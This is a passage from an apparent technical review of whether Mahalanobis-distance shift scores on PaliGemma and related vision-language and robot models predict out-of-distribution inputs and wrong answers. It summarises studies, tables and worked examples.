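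### Do more robust models have lower correlations?

Huang and colleagues conclude that more robust fine-tuning methods have lower image–joint and question–joint correlations. They suggest that these methods make the model less sensitive to particular pairings of image and question. Their accuracy figures only weakly support this.

SPD has the highest average OOD accuracy and by far the lowest image correlation, but its question correlation is slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning's. FTP is a clearer exception. It has the highest accuracy on the far sets and the smallest gap between VQAv2 and the OOD sets, about 20 points compared with 23 to 27 for the other fine-tuned versions. But its image correlation of 0.34 ties for the highest, and its question correlation of 0.58 is well above ordinary fine-tuning's.

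Across the five fine-tuned versions, average OOD accuracy has a correlation of −0.72 with the question–joint figures and −0.18 with the image–joint figures. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which with five points requires a correlation stronger than about 0.88. The first correlation also changes from −0.72 to +0.68 if the pre-trained model is included, because that model has both the lowest question–joint figure and the lowest accuracy.

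### What the highest scores contain

Huang and colleagues also checked which inputs with joint scores above 60 had an image score above 45 or a question score above 50.

| What is unusual on its own | Share of inputs with a high joint score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 45.83% |
| Image only | 9.68% |
| Both | 14.76% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 29.73% |

About 61% of these inputs have an unusual question and 24% an unusual image. But the cut-offs exaggerate the difference. The question cut-off of 50 is 29% above VQAv2's average question score, while the image cut-off of 45 is 62% above its average image score. OK-VQA's average question score is 48.20, just below the cut-off, but no test set has an average image score above 32.92. A fairer comparison would set both cut-offs at the same percentile of VQAv2's scores.

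Nearly 30% of the inputs have a high joint score although neither the image nor the question is unusual on its own. In some of these, both scores may fall just below the cutoff, such as 44 for the image and 49 for the question. Others may combine an ordinary image and an ordinary question in an unusual way, and a joint score could be most useful for these.

Averaging can also hide unusual combinations of image and question. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.8, the point (1, −1) had a distance of 3.16 because the features usually rise and fall together. If one feature came from the image and the other from the question, their average would be zero, which is the training mean, so the distance would also be zero. PaliGemma's layers mix the two inputs before the averaging, so a mismatch may still affect other features, but this isn't guaranteed.

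Huang and colleagues inspected 50 inputs from each of four regions of the score distribution, from the lowest scores to the highest. Images with low scores showed common subjects such as cats, giraffes, skateboards, pizza and buses. Images with high scores tended to be close-ups with fewer objects. But some images of similar objects had very different scores. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model represents these images poorly, or that training with different questions and answers pushed their embeddings apart. In either case, a high image score doesn't always mean that the subject was rare in training.

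Low-scoring questions asked about simple things, such as the colour of a cat or what a man is doing. High-scoring questions more often required outside knowledge or reading, such as what feed a breed of horse needs or what a delivery company is called. But questions that require the same skill can get different scores. Questions about the brand of a bike and the number in lights on a bus scored low, while one about the brand of a watch scored high. Reading a number on a bus can be as hard as reading a company's name, so a low question score is weak evidence that the model can do what the question requires.

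### Attention at high scores

Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from every other token. For a token *t*, Huang and colleagues divide its total attention to the *M* question tokens by its total attention to the *N* image tokens:

$$\mathrm{MI}(t)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}a(t,q_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}a(t,v_i)}$$

Here *a* is the attention weight, averaged over the model's attention heads. The ratio is then averaged separately over the question tokens and the image tokens.

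With ordinary fine-tuning, the average ratio for question tokens is 1.90 for inputs with a joint score below 60 and 1.42 for inputs above 60. At these ratios, a token gives 34% and 41% of its attention to the image, respectively. The ratio is lower for the higher-scoring inputs in all six versions of PaliGemma. It also falls slightly for image tokens, from 0.75 to 0.66 with ordinary fine-tuning.

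Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may rely partly on shortcuts in the wording to answer familiar questions, and rely more on the image when the question is unfamiliar. But question length also affects the ratio, which sums attention over all question tokens. If attention per token stayed the same, shortening a question from eight tokens to six would lower the ratio by about as much as the observed fall. Length probably doesn't explain the result, because the high-scoring questions they show are mostly longer than the familiar ones, but comparing questions of equal length would settle this.

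They also suggest that a robust model might combine a high ratio for question tokens with a low ratio for image tokens. None of the models they tested clearly has both. FTP has the highest question ratio (2.72) but the second-highest image ratio (0.92). SPD has the lowest image ratio (0.61), but its question ratio of 1.93 is the second lowest of the five fine-tuned versions.

These averages are the source of the earlier estimate that at most about 4% of inputs score above 60. If *p* is that share and the overall figure of 1.89 is a plain average over inputs, then

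$$1.90(1-p)+1.42p=1.89,\qquad p=\frac{0.01}{0.48}\approx2.1\%$$

Rounding could shift each of the three averages by up to 0.005, so *p* could be from 0 to about 4.2% (0.02/0.48). For the other five versions, *p* is at most 2.3%. If 60 were the median, as Huang and colleagues roughly describe it, the overall average would be 1.66.

If the highest scores make up about 2.1% of the 806,867 inputs in the ten test sets, there are about 17,000 of them. The three far sets have only 13,219 inputs in total, so some of the highest scores would have to come from VQAv2 and its variants. Those sets mostly use the same collection of photographs as the training data, which may be another reason unusual questions are so common among the highest scores.

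### Fine-tuning and detection in other models

No published study appears to have compared how full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompt tuning each affect Mahalanobis scores in the same vision-language model. (Prompt tuning trains a few added input vectors and leaves the model's weights fixed.) The available results come from different models and often concern other scores.

Full fine-tuning can improve Mahalanobis detection. Janiak and colleagues tested a vision transformer with ImageNet as the familiar data. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 53.2% of unfamiliar images before fine-tuning on ImageNet and 35.7% afterwards. EVA02, another image model, did not improve after fine-tuning on a larger set of categories (53.4% before and 56.5% after), so the gain may require fine-tuning on the data that define what is familiar.

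That study used class-conditional distances, so its result may not carry over to PaliGemma's single Gaussian. Janiak and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to move the class means further apart without much changing the spread within each class. Suppose two equally common classes have means at −3 and 3 and unit variance, and a new input lies at 6. The input is 3 standard deviations from the nearest class mean, and its single-Gaussian distance is 1.90. If fine-tuning moves the means to −6 and 6 and the input to 9, the input is still 3 standard deviations from the nearest mean, but its single-Gaussian distance falls to 1.48.

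The amount of training data also matters. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned an image model on ImageNet in several ways. One of their detection scores compares an image's features with those of the nearest training images. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images this score wrongly accepted, again with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Adapters are small trained modules added to a frozen model.

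| Method | 2 images per class | 16 images per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.8 | 49.8 | 43.3 |
| Linear probing (features unchanged) | 55.6 | 57.7 | 62.6 |
| Adapters | 53.0 | 47.3 | 59.6 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 54.3 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

Full fine-tuning gave by far the worst features for detection with two images per class, but the best with all the images. On a dataset of food photographs, however, adapters did better than full fine-tuning even with all the data (1.4% against 3.6%). LoRA, like adapters, leaves the original weights fixed, but Dong and colleagues did not test it.

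*How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) studied prompt tuning in CLIP, using 16 images from each category of Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. New images were scored by their similarity to the nearest category's text embedding. CLIP wrongly accepted 38.0% of unfamiliar images before tuning and 5.9% with the best prompt-tuning method, although the angles between image and text embeddings changed by only a few degrees.

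Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's image encoder frozen and changes only the text embeddings, so it would not have changed a Mahalanobis score computed on the image features. When Ming and Li tried such a score, it wrongly accepted 46.3% of unfamiliar images, compared with 14.0% for the highest softmax probability of a classifier trained on CLIP's image encoder. They suggest that the features may not follow a Gaussian distribution within each class and that 16 images per category are too few to estimate the covariance well.

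The closest result for LoRA comes from a text-only model. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) tests a small language model fine-tuned on 100 medical questions and answers. A Mahalanobis detector flagged 25% to 49% of questions from three related subjects, such as anatomy and nutrition, and 77% to 96% from two distant ones. The weakness on related subjects resembles PaliGemma's results on the near sets, but 100 examples are very few for fitting a covariance matrix. The experiment also has no comparison with the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether LoRA made detection better or worse.

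Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of VQAv2, but measured only accuracy. The model scored 95.80% on VQAv2 and 26.56% on the far sets, compared with 86.29% and 37.77% for LoRA on the full training set. Full fine-tuning may specialize the model more to VQAv2, but 95.80% is suspiciously high, since PaliGemma's developers reached 83.2% with full fine-tuning on all the data.

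How researchers combine the tokens may matter as much as how they fine-tune. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to fine-tuned models that control robots from images and instructions. It computes a separate distance for each token position and takes the largest, so a single unusual token can raise the score without being averaged away. This worked better than a single distance for the whole input. For PaliGemma, the method would be easiest to apply to the 256 image positions, which always correspond to the same parts of the photograph. The question would need a different treatment because the word at a given position changes from one question to the next.

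## Can the score pick out the individual answers that will be wrong?

Mahalanobis distance often detects unfamiliar inputs, but there is little evidence that the distance on its own can identify wrong answers. Huang and colleagues compare average scores with average accuracies, and neither PaliGemma paper reports how well an individual input's distance predicts an error. The available tests use older VQA models, CLIP and models that control robots.

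### Detecting unfamiliar images and questions

In 2024, Shi and Lee published a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in VQA, with VQAv2 as the familiar data and five other datasets as sources of unfamiliar inputs. They also made mixed pairs by replacing either the image or the question in a VQAv2 example with a random one from another dataset. The table shows the AUROC for telling each kind of unfamiliar input from VQAv2, using features from their main model, X-VLM. Answer confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer.

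| Unfamiliar inputs | What is new | Image distance | Question distance | Joint distance | Answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | Image and question | 0.967 | 0.593 | 0.852 | 0.714 |
| CLEVR (computer-drawn shapes) | Image and question | 0.988 | 0.940 | 0.784 | 0.670 |
| Abstract Scenes (clip art) | Image | 0.999 | 0.530 | 0.705 | 0.656 |
| GQA (generated questions) | Question | 0.442 | 0.686 | 0.534 | 0.583 |
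| Mixed pairs | Question | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.685 | 0.605 |
| Mixed pairs | Image | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.549 |
| QRPE | Only the pairing | 0.592 | 0.432 | 0.619 | 0.726 |

Shi and Lee compared 28 combinations of model and score. X-VLM's image distance ranked sixth by average AUROC over the seven tests (0.746), and its joint distance ranked tenth (0.688). The best score (0.817) came from a separate model trained to generate VQAv2 questions from images, which rates each image-question pair by how probable the question is given the image. A score based on how strongly X-VLM's attention concentrates on single tokens or image regions ranked second (0.811).

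The joint distance did worse than the image distance or the question distance on every test except QRPE. Shi and Lee suggest that combining the two inputs dilutes the information from each. For example, the image distance separates clip art from photographs almost perfectly, but the AUROC falls to 0.705 when the features also depend on an ordinary question. Tracking the image and question distances separately may therefore work better for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

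On GQA, the joint distance was barely better than chance, even though X-VLM's accuracy was only 55.8% there, compared with 78.4% on VQAv2. Some of that gap may reflect harder questions, but the best model trained on GQA reached 73.6%. A classifier trained on examples of both datasets could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.936, so the distance failed to capture a difference that was present in the data and probably mattered for accuracy.

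QRPE pairs familiar images with familiar questions that don't fit them, such as a question about a dog when the photograph has no dog. Neither part is unusual on its own, so only the joint distance has much chance of detecting these pairs. The joint distance had an AUROC of 0.619 for X-VLM. The *Supplementary for Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering* lists 0.685 and 0.700 for two older and less accurate models, MCAN and BUTD. Answer confidence did better with MCAN (0.739) and X-VLM (0.726), and about equally well with BUTD (0.698).

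Of the seven tests, this one is the closest to failure prediction, because a question about something absent from the image has no good short answer. It is also the only one where X-VLM's answer confidence beat all three distances.

### Why a good detector can miss most errors

Suppose a model answers 900 familiar questions with 80% accuracy and 100 unfamiliar questions with 40% accuracy.

| | Right | Wrong |
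|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 720 | 180 |
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 60 |

A perfect detector flags the 100 unfamiliar questions and no others. This catches only 60 of the 240 wrong answers, and it also flags 40 right ones. For a score that only separates flagged from unflagged inputs, the AUROC for errors depends on the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that it flags:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac12\left(\frac{60}{240}-\frac{40}{760}\right)\approx 0.60$$

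The same detector has an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliar inputs. To find the other 180 errors, the score would have to rank the familiar questions by difficulty, which distance from the training data isn't designed to do.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is more useful when accuracy differs greatly between them and familiar ones. PaliGemma's accuracy is 86% on VQAv2 and 23% on VizWiz. In an equal mixture of the two, a score that perfectly separated VizWiz from VQAv2 but carried no other information would have an AUROC for errors of about 0.82. As in the earlier example of two pooled test sets, it would be no better than chance at predicting errors within either dataset.

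### Declining to answer

Failure prediction can let a model decline questions it would probably get wrong. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* tested this in 2023 on mixtures of VQAv2 and AdVQA, a dataset of questions that people wrote to make a model fail. It measured the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its average error on them at 1%.

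OFA-Large, one of the strongest VQA models of its time, could answer 16.3% of VQAv2 questions at 1% risk, using output probabilities to decide which ones to answer. When AdVQA questions made up 10% of the mixture, that share fell to 1.3%, although accuracy over all questions fell by only three points. At 1% risk, each wrong answer must be offset by 99 right ones, so a few confident mistakes are enough to sharply reduce the share of questions the model can answer.

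A trained selector did much better. It is a small network that predicts an answer's accuracy from the model's image, question, joint and answer features. To get realistic training labels, the researchers split the training data into ten parts. For each part, they trained a VQA model on the other nine and recorded how accurately it answered the held-out questions. With this selector, OFA-Large could answer 32.9% of VQAv2 questions and 25.4% of the mixture at 1% risk.

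The researchers also gave a selector an OOD detection score as an extra input. They tried the distance to the nearest training examples and the score from SSD, a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance.

| Selector | Share answered at 1% risk | Share answered at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Without a detection score | 19.05% | 41.83% |
| With nearest-neighbour distance | 19.92% | 41.78% |
| With SSD | 18.99% | 41.90% |

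Neither score made a real difference. The gain of 0.9 points from nearest-neighbour distance could easily be noise, since it comes from a single run and disappears at 5% risk. Adding OOD questions from VizWiz and OK-VQA to the selector's training data slightly lowered its coverage at 1% risk, from 19.00% to 18.48%.

This was a difficult test for distance because AdVQA's inputs are almost as familiar as VQAv2's, and the selector could already use the features that such distances are computed from. Distance might have done better on a mixture with VizWiz, but the AdVQA test suggests that it adds little when the hard questions resemble the training data.

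### Gaussian models of CLIP's features

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the text embedding of each category name. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several scores for finding CLIP's mistakes. Over ten image datasets, the highest softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.822. Three scores from work on OOD detection did worse, averaging 0.725, 0.650 and 0.594. None of the three was a Mahalanobis distance, but the result fits the earlier two-by-two table because scores designed to find unfamiliar inputs were poor at finding errors.

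Their own method, TrustVLM, adds a check against labelled images. It averages the embeddings of 16 training images for each category, then measures how similar a new image is to the average for the category CLIP chose. This similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.772, below that of the softmax probability, but adding the two gave 0.870.

*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* replaces the average with a Gaussian for each class. The method requires no training and leaves CLIP unchanged. It projects all training embeddings onto the 128 directions with the most variance, then computes a mean and covariance for each class, whereas Lee and colleagues used one covariance for all classes.

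For a new image, CLIP chooses a category *ĉ* as usual. The method computes the density of the image's features *z* under every category's Gaussian and converts these densities into a probability for *ĉ*. It averages this probability with CLIP's own softmax probability for the same category:

$$u=1-\frac12\left(p_{\text{CLIP}}(\hat c)+\frac{\mathcal N(z;\mu_{\hat c},\Sigma_{\hat c})}{\sum_c \mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)}\right)$$

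A high *u* means the answer is likely to be wrong. The Gaussians act as a second classifier, built from labelled images, and *u* rises when this classifier disagrees with CLIP's choice. But *u* does not measure distance from the training data, because dividing by the sum removes the overall level of the densities. If two categories have log-densities of −50 and −52, the first gets a probability of 0.88. For an image much further from both, with log-densities of −500 and −502, the probability is the same.

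That makes the method's success less relevant to shift scores. The method did best on datasets such as EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, where its AUROC was 0.976. CLIP alone classifies 42% of these photographs correctly, but accuracy rose to 84% when Dong and colleagues let their category averages help choose the label. A classifier that has seen labelled satellite photographs can correct many of CLIP's mistakes, so its disagreement with CLIP is a good sign that CLIP is wrong.

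To test the method under shift, the researchers fitted the Gaussians on ImageNet and applied them to three variants of it. ImageNetV2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted ones, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are hard for image classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for finding CLIP's errors. The diagonal version ignores correlations between the 128 directions.

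| Test set | Highest softmax probability | TrustVLM | Gaussians, full covariance | Gaussians, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.880 | 0.868 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.813 | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.761 | 0.643 | 0.688 | 0.703 |

The other baselines on ImageNet all had a lower AUROC than the Gaussians. They were the highest cosine similarity, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, temperature scaling (which rescales the outputs before the softmax), Zero (which averages over altered copies of the image) and ProLIP (which represents images as distributions). The softmax figure of 0.842 is probably too high, because the paper gives the same figure for a different model, SigLIP. Dong and colleagues measured 0.810 for the same version of CLIP.

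The method's advantage over the softmax shrinks on corrupted images and reverses on ImageNet-A, whose photographs are the hardest for classifiers. Even on ordinary ImageNet images, the method is far from reliable, since a cut-off that keeps 95% of CLIP's right answers also keeps 54% of its wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues use Gaussians differently, in a method called DDA-UQ. They fit one mean per category and a single shared covariance, as in the 2018 detector. From these they compute two numbers for each image:

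$$E_{\text{den}}(z)=-\log\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma),\qquad E_{\text{amb}}(z)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P(c\mid z)\log P(c\mid z)$$

*C* is the number of categories. The first number is high for images far from every category, so it behaves much like a squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean. The second is high when several categories are about equally plausible. In the earlier example with class means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), the point (0, 0) has the highest possible ambiguity. The point (3, 10) has almost none, but it lies 10 standard deviations from the nearest mean.

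The method keeps CLIP frozen and trains a small network to predict the risk of error from the two numbers and the image embedding. The network's training targets also reflect how serious each mistake is and how narrow the margin was for each correct answer. During use, each unlabelled test image slightly shifts the Gaussians' category means and covariance, in proportion to how probable each category is for that image.

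The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors after training on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet's categories. MCM uses only CLIP's image–text similarities. ViLU is a trained error predictor that doesn't use Gaussians, and DOTA is a method for adapting to unlabelled test data.

| Test set | CLIP's accuracy | MCM | ViLU | ViLU with DOTA | DDA-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
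| ImageNet | 66.7% | 0.808 | 0.895 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.3% | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.841 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet-C | 46.8% | 0.721 | 0.734 | 0.805 | 0.863 |

DDA-UQ has the highest AUROC on all three sets, but on the two shifted sets its lead over ViLU shrinks by about half when ViLU can also adapt to the test data. Zhou and colleagues also compared DDA-UQ with six other baselines: temperature scaling, entropy, Doctor, Rel-U, ProbVLM and BayesVLM. The best of these reached an AUROC of 0.839 on ImageNet-R and 0.807 on ImageNet-C. Some of the baseline figures look doubtful, because temperature scaling and Rel-U each have the same AUROC and false-positive rate on ImageNet-C as on ImageNet.

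On Caltech-101, adding two Gaussian measures, distance and ambiguity, to a network that used only image features raised the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.928, and the remaining parts of the method raised it to 0.952. But the researchers added distance and ambiguity at the same time, so the first gain could come mainly from ambiguity, which isn't a shift score.

Both methods use frozen CLIP encoders and a fixed list of categories. PaliGemma generates free-form answers, and fine-tuning changes its features, so these results are only indirect evidence about its shift score. The results suggest that Gaussian models of features can help find errors when labelled classes are available and the model's own confidence is part of the score. Neither study tests distance from all the training data as a score by itself.

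### More accurate on less familiar images

In the last table, CLIP is more accurate on ImageNet-R (74.3%) than on ImageNet (66.7%), even though ImageNet-R includes cartoons, which look less like ImageNet's photographs than other photographs do. Dong and colleagues found nearly the same figures, 74.19% and 66.68%.

CLIP is more accurate on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, so treating distance from ImageNet as a warning would mean distrusting the images CLIP classifies better. In an equal mixture of the two sets, a perfect detector of ImageNet-R would flag 53% of the right answers and 44% of the wrong ones. The detector's AUROC for errors would be 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

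The comparison has two limits. First, ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so CLIP probably had fewer wrong labels to choose from. Second, CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web images rather than from ImageNet, and those images must include many drawings and cartoons. ImageNet-R's cartoons may be far from the reference data but still familiar to the model, which can also happen when PaliGemma's reference is VQAv2.

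DDA-UQ does well on ImageNet-R partly because its category means move towards the cartoons as they arrive, so the new style no longer counts as unusual. A shift score instead keeps the training data as a fixed reference. Updating this reference in the same way might make the score better at finding errors among the new inputs, but it would gradually lose its ability to show that the inputs had changed.

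### Failure detection in robots

The closest tests on fine-tuned multimodal models come from robotics. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, so researchers can check whether a score calculated during the attempt predicts failure.

*SAFE* (2025) compares many such scores in simulated tasks. Its Mahalanobis baseline fits one Gaussian to features from successful attempts and another to features from failed ones. The score is the distance to the successes minus the distance to the failures. SAFE's own detector is a small network trained on the same labelled attempts. The table shows the AUROC for detecting failure, on tasks used to train the detectors and on new ones.

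| Robot model and simulator | Mahalanobis, known tasks | Mahalanobis, new tasks | SAFE network, known tasks | SAFE network, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.620 | 0.589 | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.936 | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.771 | 0.743 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.884 | 0.528 | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.814 | 0.780 |

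On known tasks, the Mahalanobis baseline was almost as good as the trained network. On new tasks its average fell by 13 points, mostly because it dropped to near chance on SimplerEnv. Each SimplerEnv split held out only one task in four, so that figure is uncertain. For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, the two models that produce output probabilities, the baseline still averaged 0.713 on new tasks, compared with 0.616 for the best score based on those probabilities.

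However, this baseline learns from failures, which a shift score does not. Its score is the distance of a robot's features from the successes minus their distance from the failures. Features 50 units from both therefore score 0, even though they are unlike anything in the data. So the result shows that the features contain information about failure, but not that distance from the training data reveals it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also fit separate Gaussians to successes and failures for their Mahalanobis baselines.

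The SAFE network follows research on hallucinations in language models, where classifiers are trained on hidden states to separate true answers from invented ones. These classifiers also need examples of known errors. Anyone who could collect such examples for new data would already have the correct answers needed to measure a VQA model's accuracy directly.

*VLA-FAIL* provides a more relevant test, because its distance uses only the fine-tuning data, not failed attempts. One of its two robot models, π0.5, is also built on PaliGemma. The study compares the distance with action consistency, which measures how much the robot's new plan differs from the unexecuted part of its previous one.

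The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better and 1 is perfect. Random scoring would get an area equal to the share of attempts that fail. That share varies between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The real-robot figures are plain averages over six tasks.

| Robot model and tasks | Distance | Action consistency | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
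| π0.5, real robot | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| X-VLA, real robot | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| X-VLA, simulated | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Distance was less accurate than action consistency in every row, and combining the two was no better than action consistency alone. Results varied between tasks. With π0.5, distance matched action consistency on a stacking task, scoring 0.95, but scored 0.62 against 0.99 on a kitchen task. It did better than action consistency on a few tasks, including one with a drawer. According to the researchers, distance tends to help when a robot keeps repeating a failed movement or falls back on default actions that don't fit the scene.

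The researchers also value distance because it can warn of failure before the robot's movements become erratic. They measured average detection time as a fraction of the attempt, with penalties for missed failures and false alarms. By this measure, distance was faster in simulation than action consistency with X-VLA (0.20 against 0.27) but slower with π0.5 (0.52 against 0.46).

Both signals can miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction, because its features and movements may look normal throughout. A similar mistake, such as a VQA model confidently naming the wrong brand of television in an ordinary photograph, is also hard to detect, and because the model gives only a single short answer, no later behaviour can reveal the mistake.

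## Why can distance and accuracy come apart, and what can be repaired?

Even a perfectly estimated distance can't track accuracy in every case, because it is calculated without the correct answers and doesn't measure whether inputs have moved in a direction that affects the model's output. A poorly fitted Gaussian adds further errors, which researchers have found ways to reduce.

### The same inputs with different correct answers

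Suppose two test sets contain the same 1,000 pairs of photographs and questions, and 300 of the photographs are unreadable. For those 300, the annotators of the first set guessed an answer, while the annotators of the second wrote "unanswerable". The model gives the same answers on both sets. It gets 600 of the 700 readable pairs right, and 100 of its answers on the unreadable pairs match the annotators' guesses, so its accuracy is 70% on the first set and 60% on the second. The distances are identical in both sets, and better features or a better covariance estimate wouldn't make them differ, because everything that enters the formula is the same.

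Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose someone knows the full distribution of inputs and labels in the training data, and the full distribution of the new inputs. They can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if this knowledge, together with their assumptions about the shift, determines how likely each label is for each new input. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

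For example, a classifier might call an animal a dog if it has floppy ears and a cat if it doesn't. Half the animals in the training data are dogs. In that data, 90% of the dogs and 30% of the cats have floppy ears, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In a new batch of photographs, 78% of the animals have floppy ears, up from 60% in the training data.

One explanation is label shift, where class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. The batch would then be 80% dogs, and accuracy would rise to 86%. Another is covariate shift, where the inputs change but each kind of input has the same mix of labels as before. A floppy-eared animal would still be a dog 75% of the time, and accuracy would fall to 78%. Any score computed from the ears would be the same in both cases. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that nobody can verify such assumptions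 without correct labels for the new data.

The features may also lack information that a detector needs. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove this for features learned without labels. They divide each input into two independent parts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and suppose that the training task depends only on *x*₁. If the representation *z* keeps no more than the task requires, it has no mutual information with the other part:

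$$I(x_2;z)=0$$

If *z* is independent of *x*₂, no detector that uses only *z* can recognise a new category defined by *x*₂. In one example, a network trained on unlabelled faces failed to detect unfamiliar facial expressions because its features hardly responded to eyebrows and mouths. Exact independence is rare in real data, but a weaker form of the problem arises when *z* contains very little information about *x*₂.

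Yang and colleagues call this "label blindness". It applies less directly to PaliGemma, because fine-tuning on VQAv2 uses correct answers. It is also a narrower problem than the one with the two groups of annotators, since better features could fix it.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to feature-based detection even when the network was trained with labels. A classifier for cats and dogs learns the features that separate them, and an aeroplane may happen to have some of those features. They argue that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers don't remove the resulting detection errors. If they are right, distance is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is, which is already an imperfect predictor of whether the model will get it wrong.

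### Which way the inputs move

Take two equally frequent classes with means (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and unit covariance. The classifier's decision boundary is at zero on the first feature, and it ignores the second. If all the data move by (*a*, *b*), the accuracy and the average squared single-Gaussian distance become

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big[\Phi(1-a)+\Phi(1+a)\big],\qquad \overline{D_0^2}=2+\frac{a^2}{2}+b^2$$

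where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. The movement *b* raises the distance but doesn't appear in the accuracy at all.

| Change to the data | Average squared distance, single Gaussian | Average squared distance, nearest class mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.67 | 84.1% |
| Everything moves by (0, 5) | 27.0 | 26.67 | 84.1% |
| Everything moves by (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.19 | 73.9% |
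| Class means move apart to (−2, 0) and (2, 0) | 3.5 | 2.97 | 97.7% |

Moving the data by (0, 5) makes the single-Gaussian score 13.5 times as large but doesn't change accuracy. Moving the data by (1, 0) raises the score by only a quarter but lowers accuracy by ten points, because the best boundary is now at 1 on the first axis and the classifier's is still at 0. Moving the classes apart raises both the score and accuracy. Using class means instead of a single Gaussian ranks these shifts in the same order.

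Real features have many more directions that the classifier hardly uses. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet, nine of the 512 directions were enough for classification. If a shift's direction were random after rescaling by the training variance, those nine would on average account for 9/512 of its squared distance, or less than 2%. Real shifts aren't random, so the share could be much larger, but you can't calculate it from the distance alone.

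In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) call a shift benign if it doesn't degrade performance. They study pre-trained models for tabular data and argue that methods that compare only the inputs tend to raise false alarms on benign shifts. Their detector tests how easily brief retraining makes the model disagree with its original predictions on the new data. Across 14 datasets, its signal grew with how much a shift degraded performance, not with the size of the shift.

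### When distance would be informative

If data in the two-class example could only move along the first feature, distance would track lost accuracy very well. As the move grows from 1 to 2 to 3 units, the average squared distance rises from 2.5 to 4 to 6.5, and accuracy falls from 73.9% to 57.9% to 51.1%. This may be why Seegmiller and Preum found that shift and lost accuracy grew together over time, but not across different kinds of change.

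More generally, distance is informative if the chance of a wrong answer rises with distance in the same way in every test set *T*:

$$P_T(\text{wrong}\mid D=d)=g(d),\qquad g\ \text{increasing}$$

The error rate of a test set is then the average of *g*(*D*) over its inputs. The average distance determines the error rate only if *g* is also a straight line. Suppose the model gets 10% of answers wrong at distances below 50 and 60% wrong at distances above 50. If every input in a test set is at distance 45, the error rate is 10%. If half the inputs are at 30 and half at 60, the average distance is still 45, but the error rate is 35%.

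Covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the new inputs in the two-class example all lie close to (0, 0), and each kind of input keeps the same mix of labels. Accuracy would be about 50%, even though these inputs have the lowest possible single-Gaussian distance.

Garg and colleagues explain that, under covariate shift, one can estimate accuracy on the new data from labelled examples of the original data by giving more weight to those that are more common among the new inputs. This works only if the original data include every kind of input in the new data. The inputs with the highest shift scores are the least likely to have labelled counterparts, so the estimate is least reliable for them.

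For PaliGemma, the assumption of a single function *g* looks doubtful, because AdVQA and VQAv2 have nearly the same average joint distance but accuracy is 36 points lower on AdVQA.

### Feature vectors that vary too much in length

The fit of the Gaussian is easier to improve. Müller and Hein traced many of its problems to the length (norm) of the feature vectors. If features follow a normal distribution with means μᵢ and variances λᵢ along the eigenvectors of the covariance, then the squared length has

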